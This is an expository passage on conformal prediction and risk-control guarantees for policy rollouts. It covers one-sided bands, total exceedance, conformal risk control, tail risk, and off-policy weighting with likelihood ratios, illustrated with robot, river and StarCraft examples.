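All these methods need many separate rollouts. A river manager may have only a single monthly record of one river. Successive months resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable, and the rank argument does not apply directly.

Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, avoid this problem by transforming the record. They assume that the next value depends only on the last few, which makes the series a Markov process, and they estimate the distribution of the next value given those few. They then replace each observed value with its position in its predicted distribution, a number between 0 and 1. If those distributions were exactly right, the positions would be independent and uniform even though the values are not. For example, a cost of 50 might fall near the middle of its predicted distribution after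 a month that cost 48, but near the top after a month that cost 5.

From there the method resembles PCQR. The score is a position's distance from ½. For each candidate next value, the method adds the candidate to the record, re-estimates the distributions and computes all the scores. It keeps the candidate if more than a fraction α of the scores, including the candidate's own, are at least as large as the candidate's.

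Coverage is only approximately 1−α because the estimated distributions are approximate. Dai and colleagues bound the error for a record of any length, but the bound includes an unknown constant. If that constant were 1 and the next value depended only on the last one, the bound's main term would exceed 100 percentage points after 10,000 steps and still be 28 points after a million. The actual error may be far smaller. Dai and colleagues also prove that coverage given the most recent values approaches 1−α as the record grows. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the proof requires the distribution of the next value to change smoothly with the previous ones.

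The process must also be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and the influence of its past must gradually fade. A river might meet these conditions once the policy has cleared the tamarisks, but not during the first months, and a StarCraft battle never meets them. The intervals also cover only one step ahead, so they can give the manager a range for next month's cost but not a band for the next 50 months.

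Other methods that Dai and colleagues discuss leave gaps between the stretches of data used for training and for calibration, to weaken the dependence between them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* also handles dependent data, using truncated rollouts and weighted subsampling to predict the total return of a policy that never stops. If the breakfast robot returns to its charging station after every trip, its owner may have the easier option of treating each trip as one rollout. This requires that the trips do not influence each other and that neither the robot nor the campus changes much from month to month.

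## Would a limit on harm serve better than coverage?

Every miss counts the same under a coverage guarantee. The breakfast robot's reward curve leaves the band whether its reward falls slightly below the lower limit or the robot falls down a flight of stairs. A delivery that goes better than the upper limit is also a miss. An operator who mainly fears damage can ask for other guarantees, most of which use the same kind of calibration.

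### A lower limit alone

The smallest change is to drop the upper line, which for the final reward alone means using f(s) − R as the score. For a whole curve, in the notation of SQBox, the score of a calibration rollout becomes

c = maxₜ (q_lo,t(s) − bₜ) / σₜ,

where σₜ is the typical shortfall at step t. With β as the score at the usual rank, the reward curve stays above q_lo,t(s) − βσₜ at every step with probability at least 1−α.

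A one-sided limit lets the operator use the whole miss rate for bad results. If the errors in a predicted final reward are normally distributed, a one-sided 90% limit lies 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction, and the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval lies 1.64 below it, so the one-sided limit is 22% closer to the prediction. Ignoring the upper line of a two-sided 90% band doesn't bring the lower line closer, and it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage either, because all the misses could be on the lower side.

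The drawback is that the operator learns nothing about how well the run might go. The guarantee still holds only on average over starting states, rollouts and calibration sets, and it doesn't limit how far below the line a bad run can end.

### The total distance outside the band

Dietterich and Hostetler propose a guarantee that takes distance into account, which they call conformal total exceedance. It shows the user the raw quantile band, with no margin added, together with a limit on how far the curve will stray from it in total. The total exceedance of a rollout is

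c = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_H,

where xₜ is the exceedance at step t, as in SQBox. The score at the usual rank, ĉ, then satisfies P(c ≤ ĉ) ≥ 1−α for a new rollout. The method needs no σₜ, so every calibration rollout can go into choosing ĉ.

In the tamarisk problem, the limits were below 10 for α = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For α = 0.01 they ranged from 22 to 414, depending on the amount of data. A total of 414 equals more than 8 units outside the band at each of the 50 steps, so the band no longer gives much information about the policy. The limits reached their target coverage in all 16 settings. Dietterich and Hostetler are not quite consistent about α = 0.05, which they call useful in their results but omit from the faithful cases listed in their conclusion.

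In StarCraft, the plain method reached the target in 9 of 16 settings, and a version with the same safety margin as SQBoxCI reached it in all 16. With the margin, most limits were between 1 and 3, which is small for a battle of 57 steps. The largest was 25, at α = 0.01.

When the curve is a running total, total exceedance gives more weight to early shortfalls than to late ones. Suppose an unexpectedly low reward at step 10 pushes the curve 5 units below the band, and the curve then runs parallel to the lower limit. Those 5 units count at each of the 41 steps from 10 to 50, for a total of 205. The same shortfall at step 50 counts as only 5. An operator who doesn't want this weighting could apply the method to the reward at each step instead. Distances above the band also count, unless the operator sums only those below it.

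The guarantee again averages over starting states, rollouts and calibration sets. It is still a coverage guarantee, but for the exceedance, which can take any value above ĉ in the worst 10% of rollouts.

### A loss limit for every miss rate

Instead of settling on one α, an operator can look at all of them. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, plot a curve of limits on the loss L, a number that is larger for worse outcomes. For each α, the limit ℓ_α satisfies

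P(L ≤ ℓ_α) ≥ 1−α.

If the data come from the policy itself, the usual rank is enough. With 999 rollouts, the 900th smallest loss is the limit for α = 0.1 and the 990th smallest is the limit for α = 0.01. Below α = 0.001, the limit is the largest possible loss. Ek and colleagues define the curve's informativeness as the highest coverage at which the limit is below that maximum, which here is 99.9%. The curves can show that two policies with the same limit at 90% coverage have very different limits at 99%.

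Their method is designed for a harder case, in which the records come from an older policy. It uses the same ratio of probabilities as PACOPP, but as a weight for each record, and the new case needs a weight too. If the new case could have a weight of 50 and the calibration records had a total weight of 500, a limit with more than about 91% coverage would be uninformative.

The operator may also be unsure how the old policy chose actions. A factor Γ bounds how far the true odds of each action may be from the assumed ones. With Γ = 2, the true odds may be anywhere from half to twice the assumed odds. The method gives losses above a candidate limit the largest weight compatible with Γ and losses below it the smallest. A larger Γ makes the assumption more plausible but raises the limits. In simulations with 1,000 records and a known old policy, the limits were informative at 90% coverage and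 slightly cautious. Limits from a standard weighted estimate of the quantiles had too little coverage in the tail.

Ek and colleagues treat single decisions, not multi-step rollouts. Their limits average over all the situations in which the policy acts, so a robot would get the same curve in rain as in dry weather. The guarantee also requires an α fixed in advance, so an operator who starts by choosing a tolerable loss needs a binomial limit instead.

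### Limiting the expected loss

Conformal risk control replaces the probability of a miss with an expected loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that the user can adjust a setting λ, with larger values being more cautious. Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that calibration case i would have suffered at that setting, B is the largest possible loss, and r is the expected loss the user will accept. The method picks the smallest λ for which

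(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ r,

and it guarantees that the expected loss of the new case is at most r. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, with r as the miss rate.

The proof includes the new case in the average at its largest possible loss, B, so the average loss over all n+1 cases at the chosen setting is at most r, whatever the new loss turns out to be. If the new loss were known, the same rule could have picked a setting that was equally cautious or less so. At that setting, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss equal to the expected average over all n+1 cases, which is at most r. The setting actually chosen is at least as cautious, so the new case's expected loss there is also at most r, provided that more caution never increases the loss.

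This last condition is monotonicity. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which shows how to improve on any valid rule for choosing λ, lists it alongside the requirements that losses are bounded and that the most cautious setting always meets the target. Monotonicity can easily fail for a robot. If λ slows the robot down, the robot may hit fewer obstacles but run out of battery on the way back. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at any setting at least as cautious, which helps only if the losses are nearly monotone to begin with.

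For a band, λ could be the margin and the loss could be the largest distance by which the curve falls below the lower limit. A wider margin never increases this distance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) uses a similar loss, an absolute error that counts only beyond a tolerance λ. The result is a lower limit that the curve undershoots by at most r on average. Widening the band makes the forecast more pessimistic but doesn't make the robot any safer.

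To limit the damage itself, λ has to change what happens. It could be a launch threshold, so that the robot goes out only if its predicted reward is at least λ. The loss is then the damage if the robot goes and zero if it stays, and raising the threshold never increases it. With 2,000 calibration rollouts, a maximum damage of 100 and r = 0.5, the operator picks the lowest threshold at which the rollouts that pass have a total damage of at most 900. (The setting can also govern how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, as in conformal policy control.)

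The number of rollouts must be at least B/r − 1, or 199 in this example. A larger maximum loss therefore requires more rollouts, and there is no guarantee for losses without a known maximum. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that the expectation is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. In one test on medical images, the aim was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

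The average also includes the mornings on which the robot stays at home. If it goes out on one morning in four, an expected damage of 0.5 per morning allows 2 per launch. The damage per launch is not monotone, since raising the threshold may remove a harmless trip and leave the bad ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen setting hardly changes when one calibration case is removed. For a limit on the share of launches that end in a crash, the guarantee loosens by at most

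2 × max(α, 1−α) × E[K] / (n+1).

Here α is the permitted share, and K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranked list of cases when one case is left out. If K averages 5, this comes to 0.45 percentage points for α = 0.1 and 2,000 rollouts. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the model ranks the cases reasonably well. His bound for arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 is much looser. With 2,000 rollouts and 101 possible settings, the expected loss could exceed its limit by up to 0.054.

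### The average of the worst cases

An expected loss of 1 can mean that every run loses 1, or that one run in a thousand loses 1,000 and the rest lose nothing. For rare, large losses, financial analysts use two other measures. The value at risk at 90% is the loss that 90% of cases do not exceed. The conditional value at risk at 90% is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) prefers the conditional value at risk, because the value at risk does not reflect how bad the cases beyond it are.

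Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound both measures at once. They use the sorted calibration losses to compute a curve that, with probability 1−δ over the calibration data, lies everywhere below the true cumulative distribution of the loss. This curve gives an upper bound on the tail average, which they report. The guarantee is PAC, so it applies to the calibration set in hand, but it still averages over starting states and rollouts.

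Such bounds can be very conservative. The simplest way to get the curve is to lower the observed distribution everywhere by the amount that Vovk's simpler PAC method subtracts from the miss rate, which is 4.8 percentage points for 500 rollouts and δ = 0.1. This amounts to assigning the largest possible loss to 4.8% of runs. These runs make up nearly half of the worst 10%, so the bound on the average loss of the worst 10% is at least 48% of the maximum, even if no calibration rollout had a loss near the maximum. Snell and colleagues use curves that are tighter in the tail.

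*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gets closer by extending the rank argument. The n calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 gaps, and every way of spreading m new losses over those gaps is equally likely. For each arrangement, the method moves every new loss to the top of its gap and computes the tail average. It then takes the value that a share 1−δ of these averages do not exceed.

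Shi and colleagues tested this with 200 calibration examples and batches of 500. In a task of naming the objects in a photograph, the tail average of the share of missed objects differed from its permitted value by 0.33 under one of the older bounds and by 0.08 under theirs. The average label set shrank from 6.8 labels to 3.3. The 2025 method for language models was published with a finite-sample guarantee, but Shi and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. In this test the method stayed within the limit on harm in only 84% of repetitions, which they count as a failure. Their own guarantee is for one batch, such as a company's next 500 launches, and averages over calibration sets and batches together. None of these tests used reward curves.

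### Deciding whom to treat

The launch threshold can also be the product of the learning itself. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, learn a rule that decides from a person's characteristics whether to give a treatment. They give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average outcome treats everybody. Jin and Egami instead require

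P(the person is treated and does worse than without treatment) ≤ α.

For each new person, the method computes a conformal p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would cause harm, and treats only if the p-value is at most α. Nobody is observed both with and without treatment, so harm is never observed directly. A treated person who did well was certainly not harmed, but one who did badly might have done badly anyway. The method therefore calibrates on observable proxies for harm, which makes it more cautious than it would be if harm itself were observable.

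The guarantee holds for any sample size when the data come from a randomised experiment. With observational data it holds only approximately, and only if either the model of who gets treated or the model of outcomes converges to the truth as the sample grows. The method treats every outcome as either good or bad, so it counts harms without measuring their size.

The probability is an average over the experimental data and over all new people, including those the rule leaves untreated. Among 1,000 people and with α = 5%, the rule harms at most 50 on average. If it treats only 50, the guarantee would allow every one of them to be harmed, so for someone selected for treatment it is much weaker than it sounds. Jin and Egami themselves point out that treating a random 5% of people satisfies the guarantee.

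### How many safe answers before an unsafe one

Some systems run so often that a rare failure is bound to occur, and the question is when. Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times a language model can answer a given prompt before it produces an unsafe answer. If T is the number of the first unsafe answer and D is the data used for fitting and calibration, they want a lower limit L̂ for each prompt such that

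P(T ≥ L̂(prompt) | D) ≥ 1−α

with probability at least 1−δ over D. If each answer to a prompt is unsafe with probability 1 in 1,000, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 tries on average, but the 90% limit allows for only about 105 safe answers.

The difficulty is the cost of calibration. For many prompts, an unsafe answer is so rare that nobody can keep sampling until one appears. Davidov and colleagues therefore set a total budget of answers and choose how many to spend on each calibration prompt. Some prompts get none, and the rest count for more to make up for them. The guaranteed coverage is then lower than 1−α by

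√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n),

where γ is the largest weight of any prompt and n is the number of calibration prompts.

To test the method, they prompted Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with sentence openings that can lead to toxic text, and measured toxicity with a classifier. The limits had close to 90% coverage, and larger budgets gave higher limits. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees only 86% coverage. With 2,000 prompts, it would guarantee 78%.

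The guarantee averages over prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for prompts a user picks because their limits are high, or for attackers who search for prompts that break the model. Every unsafe answer also counts the same, however bad it is.

### Two policies with the same coverage

Suppose two policies have the same band, whose lower limit ends at −20, and each policy's reward curve stays inside it in 90% of runs. When policy A leaves the band, its final reward is −22. When policy B leaves the band, its final reward is −22 nine times out of ten and −1,000 the tenth time. If the loss is the negative of the final reward, the true figures are as follows.

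| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the band | 90% | 90% |
| Loss limit for α = 0.05 | 22 | 22 |
| Loss limit for α = 0.005 | 22 | 1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 10% of runs | 22 | 119.8 |
| Expected loss beyond the band | 0.2 | 9.98 |

Policy B's expected loss beyond the band is 50 times as large as policy A's, but a 90% or 95% coverage guarantee doesn't distinguish between them. If the operator knows that no run can end below −1,000, they can instead use conformal risk control to choose a lower limit that the final reward falls below by at most 1 on average. With 2,000 calibration rollouts, policy A can keep its limit of −20. If 20 of policy B's rollouts end in disaster, its limit has to drop to −949.

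There is a 37% chance that none of policy B's 100 calibration rollouts ends in disaster, in which case the recorded losses give no sign that B is worse than policy A. B would still not pass as safe under risk control, because the rule adds the worst possible undershoot, 980, to the recorded ones. But the rule would set the limit at −1,000 for both policies, and it needs at least 979 rollouts to set a better limit for either.

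## What survives when the policy or its surroundings change?

The guarantees described so far require the new rollout to come from the same policy and the same starting distribution as the calibration rollouts. But operators update their policies, and a robot calibrated in summer may still be running in winter. An operator who can specify exactly what changed can often correct the intervals for it.

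### More hard starting states

The earlier band contains 98% of the curves from easy starting states and 58% of those from hard ones, so its coverage is 90% when 80% of starting states are easy. If winter raises the share of hard states from 20% to 50%, while the policy, the band and the robot's behaviour from each state stay the same, coverage falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%. If the share of easy states instead rose to 90%, coverage would rise to 94%.

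Calibrating each group separately protects the operator from this kind of change. If the band uses one margin for easy states and another for hard states, and each gives 90% coverage in its group, then any mixture of the two groups also has 90% coverage, and the operator doesn't need to know the new proportions.

Calibrating each group separately doesn't protect against changes within a group. In the earlier example with normal errors, the 90% interval for hard states extended 47.7 to either side. If winter also raises the standard deviation of those errors from 29 to 40, the interval contains only 77% of the outcomes from hard states. A change in the mix of cases within a group can also lower coverage. With one margin for all lopsided StarCraft battles, the estimated miss rate would be 15% for a commander who later fights only with 20 Blue units, although every battle still belongs to the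 calibrated group.

### Weighting by likelihood ratios

An operator who knows how the starting distribution changed can weight each calibration rollout by a likelihood ratio, the probability of its starting state under the new distribution divided by the probability under the old one. In the winter example, easy states get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard states get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The operator then uses the weighted quantile, as in the local methods. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that this gives coverage of at least 1−α under the new distribution if the ratios are exact.

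With plenty of data, the constant-width interval in the same example widens from 23.3 to 37.2 on either side. It then contains nearly all the easy outcomes and 80% of the hard ones, so the correction restores coverage only on average. The weights also reduce the effective sample size from 2,000 rollouts to about 1,280.

For a change of policy, the ratio says how much more probable the whole rollout is under the new policy than under the old one. The probability of a rollout is a long product. Each step contributes the policy's probability of choosing the action and the world's probability of responding with the next state and reward. The world's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels and leaves

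w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy picks action a in state s. The operator can compute this without any model of the world.

The formula has three conditions that are easy to overlook. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, which rules out most old policies that always take the same action in a given state. The records must also contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the reward. If a person used to steer the robot indoors on seeing ice that its sensors missed, the records make the outdoor route look safer than it is. Finally, the world's part cancels only if the world stays the same. If the cafeteria replaces its door with one the robot cannot open, the ratio of action probabilities cannot correct for the change, and the operator needs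 new rollouts.

Errors in the ratios reduce the guaranteed coverage. Taufiq and colleagues extend a bound by Lihua Lei and Candès to changes of policy. Coverage is at least 1−α−Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error of the ratios over the old data. Ignoring the winter shift amounts to using a ratio of 1 for every rollout, which makes Δ 0.3 and lowers the guarantee from 90% to 60%. The true coverage is 78%.

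### Ratios over many steps

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy picks one of them 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.6 or 0.4. The table shows roughly how many equally weighted rollouts would be as informative as 2,000 rollouts from the old policy.

| Steps | Preferred action 60% | Preferred action 70% | Preferred action 80% |
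|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,923 | 1,724 | 1,471 |
| 10 | 1,351 | 453 | 92 |
| 20 | 913 | 103 | 4 |
| 50 | 281 | 1 | under 1 |

In the 80% column, the average ratio is 1 for any number of steps, but by step 50 almost no rollout has a ratio near 1, a problem researchers call the curse of horizon. An old rollout that took each action 25 times has a ratio of 0.000014, while one that took the preferred action every time would have a ratio of 16 billion.

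The intervals become wider because, as in the local methods, the new rollout's weight goes to an infinite score. A typical 50-step rollout of the new policy takes the preferred action 40 times, which gives it a ratio of about 15,000. The ratios of the 2,000 old rollouts have an expected total of only 2,000. The infinite score would then hold most of the weight, so a 90% interval would be the whole number line.

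### A single decision

When each case involves only one decision, there are no ratios to multiply across steps. Taufiq and colleagues weight each calibration case by its reward instead of its action. The weight is the probability density of the observed reward in that situation under the new policy, divided by its density under the old one. Computing it requires a model of the rewards for each action, and also a model of the old policy's action probabilities if they weren't recorded. The new case's weight depends on its unknown reward, so the method tries a grid of candidate rewards and keeps those that pass the conformal test.

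They tested this in a simulation with four actions, normally distributed rewards and 5,000 calibration records, averaged over ten runs. The target was 90%.

| Change of policy | Coverage, uncorrected | Length, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.0 | 90% | 9.1 |
| Small | 87% | 9.0 | 90% | 9.5 |
| Larger | 85% | 9.0 | 91% | 10.0 |

With the true ratios, the intervals for the larger change averaged 9.6 in length, so some of the extra length came from estimating the ratios. Correction isn't always needed to reach the target. On data about how relevant recommended websites were to users, coverage of the uncorrected sets rose from 91% to 96% as the new policy moved away from the old one, while coverage of the corrected sets stayed between 89% and 91%.

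Taufiq and colleagues also prove a conditional result. As the data grow, the share of situations in which coverage falls short of 1−α by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. This requires three things:

- The estimated ratios converge to the true ones.
- Under the new policy, the density of the reward near the two quantiles that bound the interval is neither close to zero nor unlimited.
- The estimates of those two quantiles converge to the truth, on average over situations.

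They call the last condition rather strong, because the operator must learn the new policy's quantiles from the old policy's records. The result also gives no convergence rate, so an operator with 2,000 records cannot tell how far coverage may still fall short.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) filters the records so that the remaining ones have the rewards the new policy would have earned. This avoids having to model the rewards in order to compute ratios. It is usually wrong to filter by drawing an action from the new policy for each record and keeping the record if the two actions match. If the old policy chose action A 80% of the time and the new one chooses A and B equally often, 80% of the matching records will still have action A.

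Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions from a third policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the new policy's divided by the old one's. Here it draws A 20% of the time and B 80%. The probability that a record has action A and passes the filter is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and for action B it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the remaining records are split equally, matching the new policy. Records from some situations may pass the filter more often than others, and the method corrects for this with weights that depend only on the situation. If the old policy's probabilities are known, coverage is at least 1−α for any number of records. PACOPP also filters old records, but is designed to give a guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set used.

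In their simulations too, direct weighting fell short of the target coverage when the reward model was wrong, while the filter kept its coverage. They also used data from an experiment at a short-video company with two million daily users. The policy decided who saw a pop-up window recommending the search function, and the reward was how often the person then searched. Most existing methods estimate only the average reward, which is not very informative here because a few people search far more than the rest. Four versions of the filter had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%.

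### Runs with a fixed number of steps

When a rollout has several decisions, a record passes the filter only if it matches at every one. In the example with actions A and B, a record matches at a single decision with probability 0.32. Of 2,000 records, about 640 pass if there is one decision, 66 if there are three, and 7 if there are five, which is too few for a finite 90% interval.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. One version keeps every record and weights it by its chance of passing the filter. Another repeats the random filtering up to 100 times and combines the intervals, which makes the result depend less on which records happened to pass. In simulations with three, four and five decisions, the methods generally reached their target coverage. But Zhang and colleagues expect them to be inefficient over long horizons and say it is unclear how to avoid this.

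Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the weights of Taufiq and colleagues to whole rollouts. The weight for a starting state and a total reward is the product of the action ratios, averaged over all old rollouts with that start and total. Averaging evens out some of the extreme values, because rollouts with very different ratios can end with the same total. But the operator has to estimate the average from training data, and a few enormous ratios can dominate the estimate.

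Foffano and colleagues also changed the score. Conformalized quantile regression moves both ends of an interval outwards by the same amount, so the result stays centred on the old policy's forecast. Suppose that forecast runs from 40 to 60 and the new policy earns 20 more. The symmetric interval must run from 20 to 80 to include the new rewards. They instead calibrate each end separately with half the miss rate, so the lower end can rise to 60 and the upper end to 80.

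The test problem is a shop that holds up to ten items and decides every day how many to order. The old policy orders at random 40% of the time and otherwise follows the best available rule. The new policies order at random between 15% and 65% of the time. Runs last 20 or 40 days, and the results are averages over 30 repetitions. Over 20 days, the symmetric intervals kept their 90% coverage for all the new policies, but only by becoming much longer when the new policy differed a lot from the old one. Calibrating the ends separately gave shorter intervals with coverage closer to the target. A method that used the weights without a conformal step lost coverage quickly as that difference grew, especially over 40 days.

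Under the paper's formulas, the largest possible ratio grows steeply with the distance between the policies. If the new policy orders at random 35% of the time instead of 40%, the largest possible ratio over 40 days is about 16. At 65% it is about 16,000 over 20 days and 270 million over 40. Foffano and colleagues bound the error of the estimated weights, but for the 20-day case the bound requires more than 13 billion training rollouts for every combination of start and total reward to bring each weight within 0.1 of its true value. The intervals did far better than this worst case suggests, though the coverage theorem, which assumes exact weights, doesn't explain why.

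Foffano and colleagues say the interval contains the policy's value, which is an average, but their theorem covers the total reward of one new run, so this is a prediction interval. None of these methods was tested on bands for whole reward curves. An operator could adapt the weights by replacing the total reward with the band's score, but would have to estimate them again for that score.

### Policies that never stop

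A policy that runs forever has no final reward to calibrate on. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. This makes the total finite, but no record contains all of it.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* replaces the missing part with a forecast. A model first learns the distribution of future reward from each state. The method then takes m observed rewards from a record and adds a random draw G from the model's distribution for the state reached at that point:

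R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹Rₘ₋₁ + γᵐG.

Calibration uses this substitute for the true total as the outcome. To correct for a new policy, the operator multiplies only m action ratios. A further ratio is needed because a new run begins in a starting state, while the method also uses states from the middle of old runs. The method draws calibration cases at random with probabilities proportional to the resulting weights, repeats the draw (50 times in the experiments), and combines the intervals.

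The choice of m is a compromise. With a small m, the substitute relies heavily on the learned tail, which may be wrong. With a large m, the ratios become extreme again. As the number of calibration cases grows, coverage falls short of 1−α by at most half the average error of the weights plus

√(2LγᵐW),

where L is the highest density of the true total and W is the average distance between the learned and true distributions of future reward, at the worst state. For γ = 0.8, L = 0.1 and W = 0.5, this term is 28 percentage points for m = 1 and 18 for m = 5. The bound is therefore loose even with perfect weights.

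Coverage in the simulations looks much better than the bound. One simulation had two states and 400 records of 30 steps, and the other had a continuous state and 200 records of the same length. With m between 1 and 5, coverage was near 90% for both the old policy and a new one, and the intervals grew longer as m increased. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution covered too little. The method's coverage was also close to 90% in Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

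The policy changes were mild, however. In the two-state problem, the new policy changed each probability by 10 percentage points. In Mountain Car, the old policy followed a trained rule 30% of the time and acted at random otherwise, and the new one followed it 20% of the time. Cutting the rollout short clearly helps with the ratios. In the two-state problem, their largest possible product was about 7.6 over five steps, compared with about 190,000 over all 30. But these tests don't show how well this works when the new policy behaves very differently from the old one.

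### Choosing how far to leave a safe policy

An operator can use old data to choose which policy to run, as well as to predict the rewards of a finished new policy. Estimating the risk of many candidates and picking the boldest one that looks safe is a mistake, because this favours candidates whose risk was underestimated by chance.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make this choice part of the calibration. They start from a safe policy whose expected loss is known to be at most r, the amount the user will accept, and an optimised policy that may be dangerous. A cap κ mixes the two:

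π_κ(a|s) is proportional to min{π_new(a|s), κ × π_safe(a|s)}.

A very small κ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the safe policy drives a robot fast 10% of the time and the optimised policy does so 80% of the time. Driving fast causes a crash in 20% of cases and driving slowly in 1%, so the crash rate is 2.9% for the safe policy and 16.2% for the optimised one. If the user accepts 10%, the right cap is 1.8. The formula then gives 0.18 for fast and 0.20 for slow, so the robot drives fast 47% of the time.

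The operator doesn't know the crash rates and has only data from the safe policy, so the method starts with the smallest cap and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the recorded losses to match the capped policy and adds the largest possible loss for the new case, as in conformal risk control. It stops before the first cap at which the weighted average exceeds r. To act, the robot can draw an action from one of the two original policies and accept or reject it at random, so the user can change r without retraining anything.

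The expected loss is at most

r + max(r, B−r) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in κ when one case in the data replaces another. With r = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem requires exact weights. After several rounds of updates these are too expensive to compute, because they involve every possible order of the data, so in practice Prinster and colleagues treat all the past policies as one mixture. The theorem doesn't cover that approximation.

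In one experiment, a model chose which data points to label next, and some of them were forbidden. On three datasets, including one on robot arm movements, the method kept the share of forbidden choices at its limit of 20% while the model's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without a limit. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share to levels above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits this loose are useful for saving effort, but they are hardly a test of the kind of safety a robot's owner would need.

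The guarantee is again marginal, and it holds only if the distribution of situations stays the same. Prinster and colleagues suggest watching for changes with conformal martingales, which continually test whether new data still look exchangeable with the old.

Long rollouts would bring back the earlier problem. In the driving example, the capped policy is 4.7 times as likely to drive fast as the safe one. If the robot made five such choices in a row, 2,000 safe rollouts would have an effective sample size of only about 18. The experiments avoid this by counting each output as a single action, even when it is a whole sequence.

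### When others react to the new plan

A self-driving car that plans a faster route past a pedestrian may change what the pedestrian does. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, which in turn depends on the plan. Likelihood ratios don't help here because the car follows one fixed plan at a time and the old data contain no runs of the new one.

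They replace the ratios with a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. The procedure works in episodes.

1. Begin with a plan that keeps clear of the pedestrian's predicted path by a radius known to be safe, such as 2 metres.
2. Run the plan many times and record the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path in each run.
3. Set a calibrated radius from these deviations, using Vovk's simpler PAC formula.
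4. Before changing the plan, add the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the change could cause.
5. Run the new plan and calibrate again.

Suppose the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the planned change could move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres at any moment. A radius of 1.4 metres is then valid for the new plan before the car has driven it. As with any PAC guarantee, each calibration may fail with probability δ, and these probabilities add up over repeated updates. With δ = 5%, the chance that at least one of ten calibrations fails could be as high as 50%.

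The next plan depends on the radius, which depends on how much the plan changes, so the updates might never converge. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give conditions under which the plan and the radius both converge, and report safety and convergence in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

The weak point is the limit on the pedestrian's reactions, which has to come from knowledge of the pedestrian. This limit can also grow quickly with the length of the run. Suppose a change of plan moves the pedestrian by up to 1 centimetre at each step, and 90% of any earlier deviation carries over to the next step. The total deviation then stays below 10 centimetres. If 110% carries over, it can reach nearly 12 metres after 50 steps, and the car would have to stay off the street. The limit also assumes that small changes in the plan have correspondingly small effects, so it fails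 for a pedestrian who stops or crosses depending on a slight difference in the car's speed.
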